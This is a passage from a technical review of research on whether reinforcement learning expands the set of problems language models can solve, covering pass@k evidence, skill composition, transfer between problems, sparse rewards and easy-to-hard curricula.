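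To find where the model has difficulty, a researcher can give it the first t steps of a correct solution, let it finish, and compare its success rate with its rate when it starts from scratch. A much higher success rate with the given steps suggests that the model can carry out the later steps but has trouble reaching them by itself.

Qu tested the distinction with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Applying F and then G turns 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Each test problem required two to four operations and included both F and G. Three small models received different supervised training, followed by identical runs of GRPO. The table shows pass@64 on 150 held-out problems before and after RL. The figure after RL is an average over three runs.

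| Supervised training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 3% → 38% | 2% → 24% | 9% → 55% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

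In the row for F and G alone, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly in isolation, but none produced a correct combination in 9,600 held-out attempts. Multiplying the steps' success rates would have predicted nearly 100% success. After RL, two of the three models still produced no correct combinations.

Depending on the starting point, the same training method either expanded the set of problems a model could solve or mostly sharpened its existing ability. When a model already produced a few complete solutions before RL, training raised both pass@64 and pass@1. For Qwen3-1.7B with both operations and 300 combined examples, pass@64 was already 89% before RL, and most of the gain was in pass@1, which rose from 75% to 99%.

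### Training just beyond the pretraining range

The difficulty of the RL problems matters, as does the state of the model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on arithmetic word problems requiring 2 to 10 operations. They generated each problem from a diagram of which quantities depend on which, so they could count its operations exactly and compare every step of a response with the correct solution. A response counted as a success only if every step and the final answer were right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

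The pretrained model sometimes solved problems with 11–14 operations within 128 attempts, but almost never those with 15–20. Separate RL runs then trained the model on problems with 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. On problems within the pretraining range, every run raised pass@1 and none raised pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. Training on 11–14 operations raised pass@128 on problems of that length and on longer ones. Gains from well-chosen difficulty reached 42 points, but disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too far beyond what the model could do.

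Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the edge of competence, where the model usually fails on a single attempt but succeeds when given many. They use it to reconcile the conflicting pass@k results. On problems that pretraining covered well, they argue, RL has little left to add, so the base model catches up at large k. Yuan and colleagues offer the same explanation for their experiment, in which the base model caught up on one- and two-function problems, but on five-function problems the trained model's lead grew from 4 points at k = 1 to about 25 at k = 1,024. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems could hide such a gain.

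However, this cannot fully explain the results of Yue and colleagues. In their Omni-MATH experiment, the base model left about 31% of the test problems unsolved in 256 attempts, so there was room to improve, but RL did not reduce that share. Those problems may have needed knowledge that the model lacked, or the 2,000 training problems may have included too few that combined skills in useful ways. The controlled experiments show that expansion is possible, but they don't measure how often ordinary mathematical training meets the conditions for it.

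### Was the combination already there?

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team counts as new.

| Study | What counts as a new skill | What the model could do before RL |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Combining known functions to solve problems that were out of reach | Every function, and many pairs if given enough attempts |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues | A valid merged step that earlier training never showed | Single steps and short runs of them |
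| Qu | Complete solutions that become reachable although the parts were already known | Up to both operations, with complete solutions ranging from none to nearly all |
| Zhang and colleagues | Higher pass@128 on problems longer than those in pretraining | Up to 10 operations, and sometimes 11 to 14 |

The last definition requires the least novelty, because the model only has to continue a familiar kind of reasoning for longer. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, object to counting longer chains of the same few operations as a new skill. Merged steps meet a stricter standard, because the researchers can identify a line that the training data never contained. But a merged step may still have had a small probability before RL, since every permitted response has some probability under plain sampling.

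A sceptic can therefore argue that the base model could already produce the combinations, though rarely, and that RL only made them common. Yuan and colleagues' own data partly support this. Their base model already solved many two-function problems when given enough attempts, so RL on pairs had successes to reinforce from the start. Abdulsalam and colleagues make a related objection, that Llama may have learned general patterns of composition from the vast amount of text it was trained on before it learned the experiment's invented functions.

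The Gemma model in Qu's table most clearly supports the sceptic. It could already do both operations and had a held-out pass@64 of zero, but it still learned the combinations. Qu found in the training logs that before RL the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. RL therefore had a few successes to start from, which the held-out test had not detected.

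The held-out test could easily miss these successes. Six in 2,000 is 0.3%, so if the held-out problems were equally hard, a set of 150 would contain no solved problem about 64% of the time. If each of the six problems was solved only once, the model succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts. A researcher who looked only at the held-out result would have reported that RL created a skill the model completely lacked.

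These runs did begin with rare successes, as the sceptic says, but the later gains were not trivial. After RL, Gemma's pass@1 on the held-out problems was 48% and its pass@64 was 50%, so it solved about half of them nearly every time and almost never solved the rest. Learning from a small number of successes had enabled it to solve problems on which it had shown none. Similarly, in the string experiments, RL sharpened the model's handling of pairs, which led to expansion on problems with four and five functions.

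### What the base model needs before RL

The experiments point to three requirements: the parts, some experience of using them in sequence, and an occasional complete success.

To test whether the model must already have the component skills, Zhang and colleagues changed the story in which a problem appears, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Pretraining covered problems with up to 20 operations in one setting, but only the simplest two-operation problems in the other. RL then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, RL failed to transfer the longer reasoning to it. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The model therefore needed some practice with basic problems in the second setting during pretraining, but not with hard ones.

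Cheng and colleagues reached a similar result with invented biographies. Their questions required a model to combine facts it had memorised with facts in the prompt. A model with supervised training on the combined questions scored 90% when the chain of relations was familiar and 76% when familiar relations appeared in a new order, but only 18% when the chain included a relation absent from its training questions. RL barely improved this model. It helped much more when a model had first learned the two skills separately, and removing either skill weakened the result. That model already answered 24% to 35% of the combined questions correctly before RL, so it had many fully correct answers to learn from.

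Abdulsalam and colleagues found evidence for the second requirement by varying a weight, ρ, in the grammar. A higher ρ makes contractions more likely whenever the rules allow one. If a word permits three equally weighted expansions and one contraction, the chance of a contraction is 1/4 at ρ = 1 and 4/7 at ρ = 4. Higher values gave the model more contractions and more runs of consecutive contractions. With low values, RL never reliably produced merged steps.

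To find out which change mattered, the researchers built a control with about as many contractions as at ρ = 2 but fewer of them in a row. RL on this model gave similar results to RL at ρ = 1. Training on many examples of the parts was not enough, and the model also needed examples in which they followed one another. Direct training on combinations can serve the same purpose. Zhang and colleagues compared RL alone with a mix of supervised training and RL on the same range of problems, at equal compute, and the mix did 10.8% better on the hardest ones.

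The third requirement follows from the learning signal, since a run needs enough successful groups to start improving. This need may also explain why the other two requirements matter. Qu warns that the experiments do not yet show that testing the parts separately predicts the outcome of RL better than measuring complete successes. For example, the models that learned F and then saw 300 combined examples used G correctly inside some complete solutions but almost always failed when asked to perform G alone, so testing the parts would have wrongly suggested that they lacked G.

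Models that already knew both operations separately needed fewer combined examples before RL could improve them. After 100 combined examples, RL improved all three of these models but none of the three that knew only F.

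## Do successes on some problems carry over to unsolved ones?

Training on other problems can transfer to a problem the model used to fail, or continued sampling may happen to produce a correct solution, which RL then reinforces. Transfer can also make that first success come sooner by raising the pass rate beforehand, so it matters most for problems where waiting for a lucky success would take far too long.

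### How training on one problem affects another

Suppose a training step on problem A moves the parameters by η∇p_A, where p_A is the pass rate on A and η is a small step size. The pass rate on problem B then changes by approximately

change in p_B ≈ η ⟨∇p_A, ∇p_B⟩.

The angle brackets stand for the inner product of the two gradients, the operation written earlier with a dot. If it is positive, the step that helps A also helps B. If it is zero, the step leaves B roughly unchanged, and if it is negative, the step hurts B.

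Let s_A be the average of ∇log π(y) over correct responses to A, and s_B the same average for B. Since ∇p_A = p_A s_A, and likewise for B, dividing both sides by p_B gives

change in log p_B ≈ η p_A ⟨s_A, s_B⟩.

As before, the right-hand side does not contain p_B, but it does contain p_A. A step on B would change log p_A by η p_B ⟨s_A, s_B⟩. The inner product is the same, but this change is close to zero when B is unsolved, because p_B is tiny. With pass rates of 0.5 on A and 0.000001 on B, a step on A changes log p_B 500,000 times as much as a step on B changes log p_A.

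The effect also fades as the model masters A. The average of ∇log π(y) over all responses is zero, so s_A approaches zero when nearly all responses to A are correct. Training on problems that the model solves some of the time therefore has the largest effect on other problems.

Small effects can add up over many steps. If each step raised log p_B by 0.01, 1,000 steps would multiply p_B by about 22,000, raising it from one in a million to about 2%. If each step lowered log p_B by 0.01 instead, p_B would shrink by the same factor. But the inner product changes as the parameters change, so measuring it once is not enough to predict the result of a long run.

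*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) arranges these inner products in a matrix, with an entry for every pair of problems and solutions. In practice, many entries that link different problems are nonzero, which helps explain how training on some problems can make a model lose the ability to solve others.

Training on one version of a problem can even hurt performance on another version of it. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, derive the same kind of expression for how training on problems with hints affects performance without them. The effect is positive if the reasoning the model learns with a hint also works without it, zero if the model learns something that works only with the hint, and negative if the model comes to depend on the hint.

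### Separating transfer from delayed luck

Researchers can distinguish transfer from the reinforcement of lucky successes by leaving some unsolved problems out of training. RL cannot reinforce a lucky success on a problem that the run never presents, so any real rise in that problem's pass rate must come from training on other problems. The string experiments with nested functions had this control, because they tested the model on functions it had not practised during RL. The key-and-hammer run, in which the model learned a rule without ever trying it, is another clear case of transfer.

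The comparison still needs fresh rollouts from the base model, as many as the trained model gets, because the base model may have failed some problems by chance.

### A puzzle family with no successes

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a benchmark of artificial programming problems grouped into families that share a solution method. Some families are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tapes they carry. A solution is a small program with two kinds of parts. One removes the colour at the front of the tape and routes the robot by that colour, and the other adds a colour to the end. The researchers invented both the puzzles and the text format for the programs, so neither could have appeared in pretraining text.

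In the family called HAS, the program must accept only tapes that contain a given sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. For any one problem, this shows only that the pass rate is probably below 2.3%. Pooling the attempts gives a much tighter bound on the average. If the average pass rate were above 0.023%, or about one in 4,300, the chance of 12,800 straight failures would be less than 5%. (This holds even if some problems are easier than others, because uneven pass rates make a complete run of failures less likely.)

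Each training step used 768 rollouts, 16 for each of 48 problems. At the upper bound on the success rate, about one rollout would succeed every six steps, so RL may have had occasional successes to reinforce. But GRPO made no progress when Sun and colleagues ran it with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise.

They then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. The reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, but almost no programs passed every test. At that point they switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of the programs passed every test. The rate then rose abruptly, and the final model solved all 100 test problems.

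Delayed luck on the test problems cannot explain this result, because the run trained on 742 other problems from the same family. Luck may still have contributed to the first successes on those training problems. Sun and colleagues give the rate of full success under partial credit as below 0.01% in one passage and below 1% in another. The next stage would have begun with about one success every 13 steps at 0.01%, or about eight per step at 1%, so it is unclear how much partial credit had helped.

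Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking". The term originally described networks that memorise their training examples and only much later generalise to new ones. Here, the training reward itself stayed near zero until the jump. They interpret the jump as the moment the model discovered the key strategy, but a gradual process could look the same. If the log-odds of success rose at a constant rate, the success rate would take about as long to climb from 0.01% to 1% as from 1% to 50%, so it would seem to jump after a long period near zero.

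Nemotron, a 14-billion-parameter model, also had a long plateau and then a sudden rise on HAS. The four-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on REGEX, a family of problems about matching patterns of colours, but its performance collapsed when training continued for too long.

### What brought the jump forward

Sun and colleagues tried two ways of shortening the plateau. One, experience replay, stores successful programs and adds up to three to the group when the same problem comes up again. With replay, performance jumped earlier but then improved more slowly than in ordinary training, probably because the stored programs came from older versions of the model.

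They also added **feedback from the verifier** to replay. When a program failed, the model saw the failed tests and continued its response. This also made the jump happen earlier, but training became less stable, and the model often kept its original wrong solution after seeing the feedback.

A third experiment replaced partial credit with training on related families. The model first practised basic puzzles, then either REGEX or a family called COMPR, and finally HAS. In COMPR, the program reads the colours as binary digits and compares the resulting number with a threshold. REGEX and COMPR were about equally difficult for the models that Sun and colleagues tested. After REGEX, the model went on to solve nearly all HAS problems, but after COMPR its success rate stayed low.

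Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that REGEX and HAS both require a program to detect a pattern. In terms of the gradient formula, training on REGEX moved the parameters in a direction that made correct HAS programs more likely, and training on COMPR did not. But Sun and colleagues did not measure the gradients, and one pair of families is not enough to establish which shared feature mattered. The result does show that difficulty alone is a poor guide to transfer, which matters for any curriculum that orders problems by difficulty.

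### Can partial credit point towards a full solution?

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that partial credit will usually work as well as it did on HAS. The researchers took groups of rollouts in which no program passed every test and chose a reference program that did. They made a small update from one rollout at a time and measured how the probability of the reference program changed. To first order, this change is

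η A_i ⟨∇log π(y_i), ∇log π(y_full)⟩,

where A_i is the advantage of rollout i and y_full is the reference program.

Across 20 randomly chosen tasks, updates from some rollouts in a group made the reference program more likely, and updates from others made it less likely. These effects largely cancelled out, so the update from the whole group barely moved the model towards the full solution. A program can pass many tests by handling the common cases in a way that can't be extended to the rest, and rewarding such a program moves the model away from a complete solution. The measurement may miss some progress because it tracks only one of the many programs that would pass.

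Partial credit on HAS also levelled off with almost no full successes, as this would predict. But the model could then make progress with the all-or-nothing reward, possibly because HAS problems are so alike that a half-correct program for one contains parts that the others need. On a harder Manufactoria family called PREPEND, partial credit rose a little and then stalled, and no program passed every test during training.

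Partial credit can speed up learning when the model already has some successes. On REGEX, where the base model occasionally succeeded, starting with 100 steps of partial credit led to faster and steadier progress than using the all-or-nothing reward from the start.

### Harder, recombined and different problems

Solving new HAS puzzles shows transfer between very similar problems. To test how far transfer extends, Sun and colleagues used programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. Each program must report where every ball is at given times and succeeds only if it passes every test. Training covered six basic families, each with one complication, such as gravity, a rotating container or several balls. The base model could already solve some of these problems, so the run used the all-or-nothing reward throughout. Performance jumped around step 200 of 300.

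| Test problems | Full success after RL |
|---|---|
| Same families and difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | below 10% |
| Two complications combined | 60–70% |
| Perfectly periodic motion | near zero |

The harder levels had containers with more sides, faster balls and more objects. Before RL, the model rarely solved them and almost never solved the combined problems. These results are averages over four evaluation runs, so they do not show whether the base model would have solved some of the problems with hundreds of attempts at each.

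The success on combined problems contrasts with earlier work on mathematics by some of the same researchers, in which models rarely combined skills. The researchers suggest that combining skills is easier in programming because a model can merge two pieces of simulation code, while a mathematics problem may need a new idea to connect two methods.

In the periodic problems, the starting conditions make a ball bounce in a repeating pattern. Sun and colleagues say the failure occurs because these problems need a qualitatively different solution, but an accurate general simulator should handle periodic motion too. The test also used a different prompt format and checked the ball's position over several cycles, so unfamiliar instructions or accumulated numerical errors may explain part of the failure.

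### Ordinary training on a mixed set

DELTA used partial credit or closely related problems to get training started on HAS. Zhu and Han trained Qwen3-1.7B without such help, running GRPO for 1,200 steps on 2,000 competition mathematics problems. They tracked the 147 problems that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts at each.

On these problems, pass@8 was 2.2% before training, rose to about 24% by steps 300 to 400, and then levelled off. At step 1,200, the model still failed all 8 attempts on more than 75% of the problems. The original selection used 64 attempts per problem. A problem with a 5% pass rate would fail 8 attempts in a row about two-thirds of the time, so fewer problems would probably have remained unsolved with 64 attempts.

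The 147 problems were in the training set, so lucky successes later in training could have contributed to the rise. By step 400, the model had attempted each problem about 205 times. If every problem had the same initial pass rate, a pass@8 of 2.2% would correspond to about 0.28% per attempt, and 205 attempts would have a 44% chance of at least one success. The pass rates were surely uneven, which would lower this figure, but the model could still have first solved many of the problems by luck alone.

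Zhu and Han also tested 22 problems that met the same definition of unsolved but were never in training. The base model succeeded in 1 of 176 fresh attempts (0.6%), and after ordinary GRPO the model succeeded in 42 of 176 (23.9%). The difference is too large to be sampling luck, and training could not have reinforced any success on these problems, so this is strong evidence of transfer.

It also suggests that transfer explains much of the rise on the 147 training problems. Pass@8 is never lower than pass@1, so it was at least 23.9% on the held-out problems, about as high as on the training problems. Training on the unsolved problems themselves seems to have added little. But this comparison is rough because only 22 problems were held out. If the 42 successes came mostly from five problems, for example, the 95% interval for the share of such problems that become solvable would run from about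 8% to 45%.

Some of the newly solved problems may reflect the model learning to finish within the token limit rather than getting better at mathematics. Zhu and Han limited responses to 8,192 tokens both when they selected the unsolved problems and during training, and they penalised wrong responses that came close to the limit.

The levelling off has at least two possible causes. The solvable problems contribute less to the gradient as the model masters them, so transfer slows. The remaining problems may also need something that training on the solvable ones does not provide. On 90 AIME problems, ordinary GRPO raised pass@256 only from 57.8% to 60.0%, a difference of two problems.

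Zhu and Han then trained on unsolved problems alone, using partial solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, as hints. The base model's pass@8 on the 147 problems rose from 2.2% to 34% with a quarter of the solution in the prompt, and to 85% with the full solution. Their method starts by allowing hints of any length up to the full solution. Whenever at least half of the rollouts succeed with a shorter hint, that length becomes the problem's new maximum, and later failures do not raise it. By the end of the run, about 60% of the training prompts contained no hint.

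After training on 128 unsolved problems in this way, the model solved the 22 held-out problems in 31.8% of attempts without hints. Its lead over ordinary GRPO is small, given how few problems there were. The difference was clearer on AIME, where the model reached a pass@256 of 70.0%. Supervised training on full solutions to the same 128 problems raised success on the held-out problems to only 13.6%. Successes the model reached with help therefore carried over to unseen problems better than copied solutions did.

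### When does a first success arrive?

In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that an unsolved problem is about to be solved. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten steps on a fixed set of 1,024 difficult problems and recorded when the model first solved each one. They also measured how uncertain the model was about each token in its failed responses.

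On problems that the model soon solved, more of this uncertainty occurred in the first fifth of the response, whereas on problems that stayed unsolved, the model committed to one approach earlier. The researchers suggest that a model that is undecided at the start can more easily reach a different, correct solution.

A smaller test on programming problems found the same tendency, but it was weak. Given one problem the model solved at the next step and one it did not, the uncertainty measure ranked them correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The measure may also simply identify problems with slightly higher pass rates, which the model would solve first by luck anyway.

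To see how much chance matters, Zhu and colleagues continued training twice from the same checkpoint, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random sampling. They counted a problem as solved if any of its rollouts succeeded. In one continuation, an average of 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved, and 116 went from solved to unsolved. In the other, the numbers were about 118 and 103.

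Sampling noise is a likely explanation for much of the change in which problems were solved, since there were nearly as many losses as gains. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and makes 64 attempts, it has a 47% chance of at least one success. If the test is repeated without any training, the problem will appear newly solved about a quarter of the time and newly lost another quarter. Zhu and colleagues call the first continuation better because it had more new successes, but its net gain was smaller.

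They used the uncertainty measure to design a training method that penalises failures in groups with no successes, most heavily those that were most uncertain early on. On AIME 2024, pass@256 was 80.0%, compared with 70.0% for GRPO and 73.3% for the base model. The lead over GRPO is three of 30 problems. On Math-Beyond, a benchmark built to test whether RL goes beyond the base model, the method reached 35.9%, above GRPO at 33.7% but below the base model at 39.8%. Results with a Llama model were mixed. It is therefore uncertain whether the measure can help a model solve problems the base model never solves.

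### Gains and losses at the same time

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model on MATH and followed benchmark problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems were no longer solved. Some of the changes in both directions may be due to sampling luck.

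Chen and colleagues argue that most updates in RLVR cannot expand the set of problems a model can solve. If a problem has one success in 8 rollouts, its estimated pass rate is 1/8 and its pass@256 is already practically 100%. More training on it cannot raise that figure, but can make the model's responses less varied. This argument holds for the problem being trained on, but it leaves out the effect on other problems. If the new successes on the benchmarks are real, they must have come from training on other problems.

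In another experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no success in 8 rollouts. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks, while updating on problems with more successes led to progressively larger declines. Since every rollout in the first case had failed, the training could only make failed responses less likely. The benefit may therefore come from keeping responses varied rather than from learning to solve the problems.

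### How far transfer reaches

The clearest examples of transfer are between problems of the same general kind. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available RL-trained models with their base models on 16 benchmarks, covering mathematics, programming and knowledge-intensive subjects such as law, finance and medicine. On average, pass@1 rose by 2.9 points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others.

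Individual models varied widely around these averages. One 7-billion-parameter programming model gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 elsewhere, while a 14-billion-parameter version gained about 25 points in its own domain and 24 elsewhere. The models also differed in training data and methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the domain.

Hu and colleagues trained three models from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. None of the three improved significantly on the other two domains taken together. Training on mathematics improved performance on programming, but training on either mathematics or programming hurt performance on knowledge-intensive tasks. Training on knowledge-intensive problems improved performance on mathematics but lowered it on other knowledge-intensive tasks.

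Hu and colleagues attribute this pattern to the structure of the reasoning. Mathematics and programming both require exact steps in a fixed order, while a legal question and a medical one may have little in common. This resembles the difference between REGEX and COMPR, where a shared method mattered more than similar difficulty. But the losses don't always occur. When Hu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere.

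Hu and colleagues measured pass@1, so their results do not show whether any unsolved problems became solvable. A model can start solving a few new problems in a domain while its average there falls. But the results do suggest that training on whatever problems happen to be solvable will have limited benefits in other domains. During training on mathematics, the gap between gains in mathematics and gains elsewhere widened, then levelled off after about one pass through the data, so training for longer did not spread the benefits further.

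## Does training on easier problems first make harder ones reachable?

An easy-to-hard curriculum is designed to produce transfer. It adds easier problems to the training set and presents them before the hard ones. Either change might help without the other.

### A twenty-step problem

Suppose a problem takes several steps, each step succeeds independently with the same probability, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, the model solves a 5-step problem in 17% of its rollouts (0.7^5), but a 20-step problem in only 0.08%. In groups of 16 rollouts, about 95% of groups contain a success on the short problem, but only about 1.3% contain one on the long problem, so RL makes much faster progress on short problems. If practice on short problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves the 20-step problem in 36% of rollouts, without having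 practiced on it.

Now suppose that one of the 20 steps is new, perhaps because it requires a theorem that the short problems never need, and that the model gets this step right 0.1% of the time.

| Success rate of each familiar step | 5 familiar steps | 20 familiar steps | 19 familiar steps and 1 new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% | 0.0001% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.04% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |

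The same practice raises the pass rate in the last column about 330-fold, but only to 0.04%. Easy-to-hard training therefore depends on the easier problems teaching whatever the model lacks for the harder one.

Practice on the other steps makes the new step easier to learn later. At first, a rollout that gets the new step right has only a 0.1% chance of getting all the others right too, so the correct step almost never earns a reward. Once practice has raised accuracy on each of the other steps to 95%, that chance is 38%. About one in 166 groups of 16 rollouts then contains a success, up from one in 55,000.

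The example also assumes that a step is as reliable in a long problem as in a short one. That assumption can fail, as in Qu's experiments, where models performed each of two operations almost perfectly but never combined them.

### Small stages in a reasoning tree

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, start from the condition that a curriculum saves samples exactly when its stages together need fewer samples than learning the final task directly. If four stages need 100 samples each and learning the final task directly needs 100^4, the curriculum takes 400 samples instead of 100 million.

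They prove that such savings occur when reasoning follows a tree. At each of k steps, the model picks one of about d options, and the base model picks each with equal probability. Their test case is parity, where the input is a string of bits and the answer is the exclusive-or of the bits at a few secret positions. The model can already compute an exclusive-or, so it only has to find the positions.

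Choosing a wrong position still gives the right answer half the time, so the model has to detect which choices succeed slightly more often. Telling apart two success rates that differ by δ takes about 1/δ² samples. If only the full problem earns a reward, the right first choice raises the success rate by about 1/d^(k+1), because it helps only if all the later choices are right too. Direct training then needs at least about d^(2k+2) samples. If each stage adds one step to what the model already knows, the difference stays near 1/d, and all k + 1 stages together need about (k + 1)d² samples. Both estimates ignore logarithmic factors. In a simulation with 8 bits and 3 secret positions, training with a curriculum converged after 76 samples and direct training after 1,600,076.

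The theorem covers two curricula. One starts with the first step of the solution and adds later steps, much like the easy-to-hard schedule of the E2H Reasoner (Parashar et al., 2025). The other supplies most of a correct solution as a hint and gradually shortens the hint.

Huang and colleagues, in their paper on coverage collapse, cite a related theorem by Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025), which shows that the number of queries needed to search a reasoning tree grows exponentially with depth without hints, but only polynomially with them. For example, a tree with 4 branches at each of 10 levels has about a million endpoints. If only one is correct and the reward comes at the end, a learner may have to try most of them. A hint that gives the first nine choices leaves only four options. Once the learner knows the last choice, the hint can stop one level earlier, which again leaves four options.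 Repeating this for all 10 levels takes at most 40 tries.

These savings depend on unusually well-matched easier problems. In the setting of Bu and colleagues, every easier task is part of the hard task's solution, and the verifier has the correct intermediate answer at each depth. This is close to the step-by-step checking that removes the base model barrier in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's analysis. Ordinary collections of easier problems don't come with such checking. The comparison also uses one large gradient step for direct training and k + 1 smaller ones for the curriculum. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that other methods could do better on parity by exploiting its algebraic structure.

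The theorem also compares ordered stages with training on the hard task alone, so it can't show whether the order matters. Bu and colleagues cite a result by Ran-Milo and colleagues (2026) that suggests it may not. On a graph-traversal task, training only on long problems gives an exponentially small gradient, but learning is fast when short problems make up a reasonable share of the training set.

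### A curriculum that nobody schedules

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when short and long problems appear in random order throughout training. Each problem gives a starting state and a list of L moves. The model must apply the moves in order and earns a reward of 1 if the final state is correct.

The researchers freeze the part of their small transformer that can already apply a single move almost perfectly. RL trains only the attention layer, which sets how much weight each earlier token gets. This layer has to learn which move comes next. At first it weights all L moves equally, so the model usually applies a wrong one.

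Long problems are harder because attention is spread over more moves. Suppose the layer gives the correct move a score of 3 and every other move a score of 0. After the softmax, the correct move gets a share of e^3/(e^3 + L − 1), which is 83% for 5 moves and 31% for 45. Raising the correct move's score increases its share at every length, so in this task the higher score learned on short problems also helps on long ones.

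Let Δ be the step margin, the probability of the correct next state minus the probability of an unrelated one. Once attention has begun to favour the correct move strongly enough, the expected reward is approximately Δ^L, apart from a small chance of guessing the final state, and

gradient ∝ Δ^L (1 − Δ).

The first factor has the same form as the pass rate in the twenty-step example, and it keeps the gradient tiny on long problems until the model performs the steps reliably. The second factor shrinks the gradient on problems the model has nearly mastered. If a run contains only problems above a critical length, the initial gradient is exponentially small in problem length, and training makes little progress at first. Supervised training on every intermediate state avoids this problem.

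When training mixes short and long problems, the short ones provide a usable gradient from the start. Training on them sharpens the model's attention, which also raises Δ on longer problems until those provide a usable gradient too. The model therefore learns the problems roughly from shortest to longest, even though the training data are not sorted by length. Huang, Wen and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum.

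How smoothly training progresses depends on the ratio R between one length in the mixture and the next. If R is a small constant such as 2, the longer problems start to contribute while the shorter ones still have room to improve, and progress passes from one length to the next without a long stall. If R is very large, the model almost perfects the shorter problems before its attention is sharp enough for the longer ones. The factor 1 − Δ is then close to zero on the shorter problems, so attention sharpens very slowly. The reward on the longer problems stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly.

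In the theorems, each plateau runs from when the expected reward on one length reaches 99% to when it reaches 1% on the next. Let d be the number of possible states and C the shortest length in the mixture. For very large gaps, the plateau grows as d^(C − 1). For a constant ratio R, it grows at most as d^(CR/(C + R) − 1). With a shortest length of 6 and a ratio of 2, the exponent falls from 5 to at most 0.5.

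The analysis uses exact average gradients, so these plateaus do not come from waiting for a lucky success. Sampling could make them longer. If a model solves a short problem 99.9% of the time, fewer than 1 in 100 groups of 8 rollouts will contain a failure, and the other groups give GRPO no learning signal.

In a simulation with 96 states, RL succeeded on problems with 5 moves, but the reward stayed nearly flat in separate runs on 15 and on 45 moves. When one run mixed all three lengths, the reward rose first on 5 moves, then on 15, then on 45, with only short delays between them. When a run mixed only 5 and 35 moves, the reward on 35 moves stayed near zero throughout. Since 35-move problems are shorter than 45-move ones, the lack of a middle length seems to have mattered more than the difficulty of the longest problems.

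### Multiplication with and without the easier cases

Huang, Wen and colleagues also trained pretrained language models to multiply two N-digit numbers, rewarding only exactly correct products. They ran GRPO for 1,000 steps with 8 rollouts per problem and tested each model on 200 new problems of each length.

| Digit lengths used to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 only, or 4 only | Above 90% on the trained length within 100 steps |
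| 5 only | 0% throughout |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 | Lengths improve one after another, with some success even at 9 |
| 3, 6 and 9 | Long plateau at the next length, and 0% at 9 throughout |

The second and third rows support including easier problems. The model learned nothing from 5-digit problems alone, but it learned to solve them when the training set also contained 3- and 4-digit problems. The order of the problems was random in both runs.

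The last two rows show the effect of gaps between problem lengths. The model learned to solve some 9-digit problems only when the training set included all the lengths in between, even though 9-digit problems made up just a seventh of that set, compared with a third of the set with gaps (last row). The run with gaps might have succeeded with more training, because the theory allows for plateaus longer than 1,000 steps.

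A four-billion-parameter model could start from harder problems. It learned 4-, 5- and 6-digit multiplication in separate runs, and its skill extended to as many as 9 digits. The researchers compared two mixtures for this model too, but the mixtures differed in the length of their longest problems (10 digits in one and 18 in the other) as well as in the sizes of their gaps.

Multiplication suits the theory because longer problems mostly repeat the same steps. Huang, Wen and colleagues point out that harder problems in practice may also need rarer skills, and that their analysis doesn't cover planning or search. Training on a smooth range of problem lengths does not help with a step that appears only in the hardest problems.

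Prakash and Buvanesh's model likewise solved the large star graphs only once its training set included smaller ones. The contrast between the REGEX and COMPR puzzles in DELTA suggested that the added problems also have to involve skills that the harder ones require.

### Does the order itself matter?

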